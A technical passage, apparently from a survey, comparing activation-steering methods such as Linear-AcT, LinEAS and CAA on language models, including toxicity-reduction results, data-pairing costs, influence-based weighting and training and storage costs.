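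Dixon and colleagues got less favourable results when they used Linear-AcT at strength 1 in all layers to add seven concepts to text. On Gemma-2-2B, the concept appeared in 71% of outputs, but MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 47%. On Llama-3.2-3B, the concept appeared in only 25% of outputs, and MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 43%. Leaving the first and last layers unsteered reduced the loss of accuracy but also weakened the steering. A strength of 1 is a good starting point, but a user still has to choose which layers to steer and check how much accuracy the model loses.

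LinEAS removes some tuning choices but adds others. Rodríguez and colleagues say it removes the need to select layers by hand, but their toxicity results still use the best layer type. They also changed the training settings between tasks. For text they used batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty, and for images they used batches of 4, a learning rate of 0.0005 and a small penalty.

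### Writing pairs

Feng and colleagues call making pairs straightforward, and it is for questions with known answers. Their general method joins a question to its correct answer, then uses a sentence encoder (a model that measures similarity in meaning) to find the most similar wrong answer in a pool. Pairs made this way gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, slightly above the 61.3% from their original pairs. They still describe the reliance on pairs as a limitation they hope to reduce.

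Paired examples are also easy to produce for behaviours that a prompt can describe. Ong and colleagues used one template to write prompts that expressed or suppressed each behaviour. Toxicity is harder because someone has to rewrite each insult to be non-toxic without changing anything else. A language model can do the rewriting, but a person still has to check that it hasn't made every sentence longer or more cheerful.

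Whether pairs save labour depends on how strongly the activations of the two sentences in each pair are correlated. Suppose that labelling a comment takes five seconds and rewriting one takes a minute. If the correlation is 0.9, 32 pairs are as precise as 320 unpaired sentences from each class. Rewriting takes 32 minutes, while labelling takes 53. If the correlation is only 0.3, 46 unpaired sentences from each class are enough, and labelling them takes less than eight minutes. A public collection such as Jigsaw already has labels, so unpaired data may take no labour to collect. It may still need balancing, which can mean labelling topics as well as toxicity.

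### Cleaning unpaired data instead

Dixon and colleagues try to improve unpaired sets by giving more weight to the examples that best express the concept. They judge this with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a given example counted for more in training. Their method has four steps:

1. Write prompts with two possible endings, such as "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" followed by "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". Average the gradients that make the first ending more likely than the second. This gives a direction *q* in the space of the model's weights.
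2. For each example *z* of the concept, calculate *g*(*z*), the gradient of the model's prediction error on that example.
3. Score the example by its influence on the concept, −*q*ᵀ(*G* + *d*I)⁻¹*g*(*z*). Here *G* measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its weights, and *d* is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable. The score favours examples that would strengthen the concept with little change to other behaviour.
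4. Convert the scores into weights, separately for each layer, and use them when matching activations by rank. An example with twice the weight takes up twice as much of the distribution.

The table gives toxicity on TET, scored by the RoBERTa-based classifier, and MMLU accuracy. All methods learned from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless Jigsaw comments and ran at strength 1. For toxicity, the weights apply to the toxic comments.

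| Method | Gemma-2-2B toxic | Gemma-2-2B MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B toxic | Llama-3.2-3B MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 13.3% | 55.0% | 23.2% | 56.2% |
| Linear-AcT | 4.8% | 52.4% | 16.6% | 51.7% |
| Weighted Linear-AcT | 1.8% | 43.8% | 15.9% | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 3.6% | 52.0% | 12.0% | 55.4% |
| Weighted LinEAS | 3.3% | 52.0% | 11.2% | 55.4% |

Weighting badly damaged the models when combined with Linear-AcT. With LinEAS it did not lower MMLU scores, but the improvement was small. Weighting helped more in another test, which apparently used Jigsaw comments as prompts, where it cut LinEAS's toxicity from 4.5% to 0.9% on Gemma-2-2B and from 3.1% to 1.7% on Llama-3.2-3B.

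Part of the improvement may come from steering harder. In the earlier example, an activation had the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on toxic sentences and a harmless average of 2.5. Equal weights give a shift of −2.5. If the two highest values each get a weight of 0.4 and the other two 0.1, the toxic average rises from 5 to 6.2 and the shift grows to −3.7. Dixon and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal damage, leaving that to future work, so a stronger version of the unweighted method might have done as well.

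The weighting also reintroduces matched examples, since each prompt with two endings is a matched pair. Dixon and colleagues checked 507 synthetic items by hand. Someone who had already written hundreds of such pairs could use them to compute a CAA vector directly, but Dixon and colleagues didn't include CAA in their comparison.

The method needs a gradient for every weighted example and an estimate of *G*, which was based on 100 extracts from Wikipedia. Scoring the examples from activations alone takes less computing, but the resulting ranking correlated only weakly (0.32) with the gradient-based one. The activation-based scores weren't used for steering, so it isn't clear that the gradients are worth the extra computing.

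### Costs by method

Training times are for 32 examples per side, and storage is for Gemma2-2B unless the table says otherwise.

| Method | Examples in published work | Training | Numbers stored | Main choices left | Folds into weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI-C | 32 per side to 5,918 labelled answers | 4 seconds | 60,000 | Strength, heads or layers | Yes |
| Linear-AcT | 32 to 2,048 per side | 16 seconds | 120,000–240,000 | Layers | Yes, without the range restriction |
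| LinEAS | 32 to 2,000 per side | 564 seconds | 240,000 | Layers, steps, penalty | Yes |
| Weighted LinEAS | 32 to 2,000 per side, plus contrasting endings | LinEAS plus influence scores | As LinEAS | As LinEAS, plus how sharply to weight | Yes |
| CAA | About 50 to 1,000 pairs | Forward passes only | 2,300 for one layer | Strength, layer | Yes, if it also steers the prompt |
| AUSteer | 300 to 1,000 pairs | Forward passes only | At most 100, on any model | Strength, number of activations | Yes |
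| Reinforcement learning | 32 per side, plus a scoring classifier | 5,940 seconds | 800,000 | Training settings | Yes |
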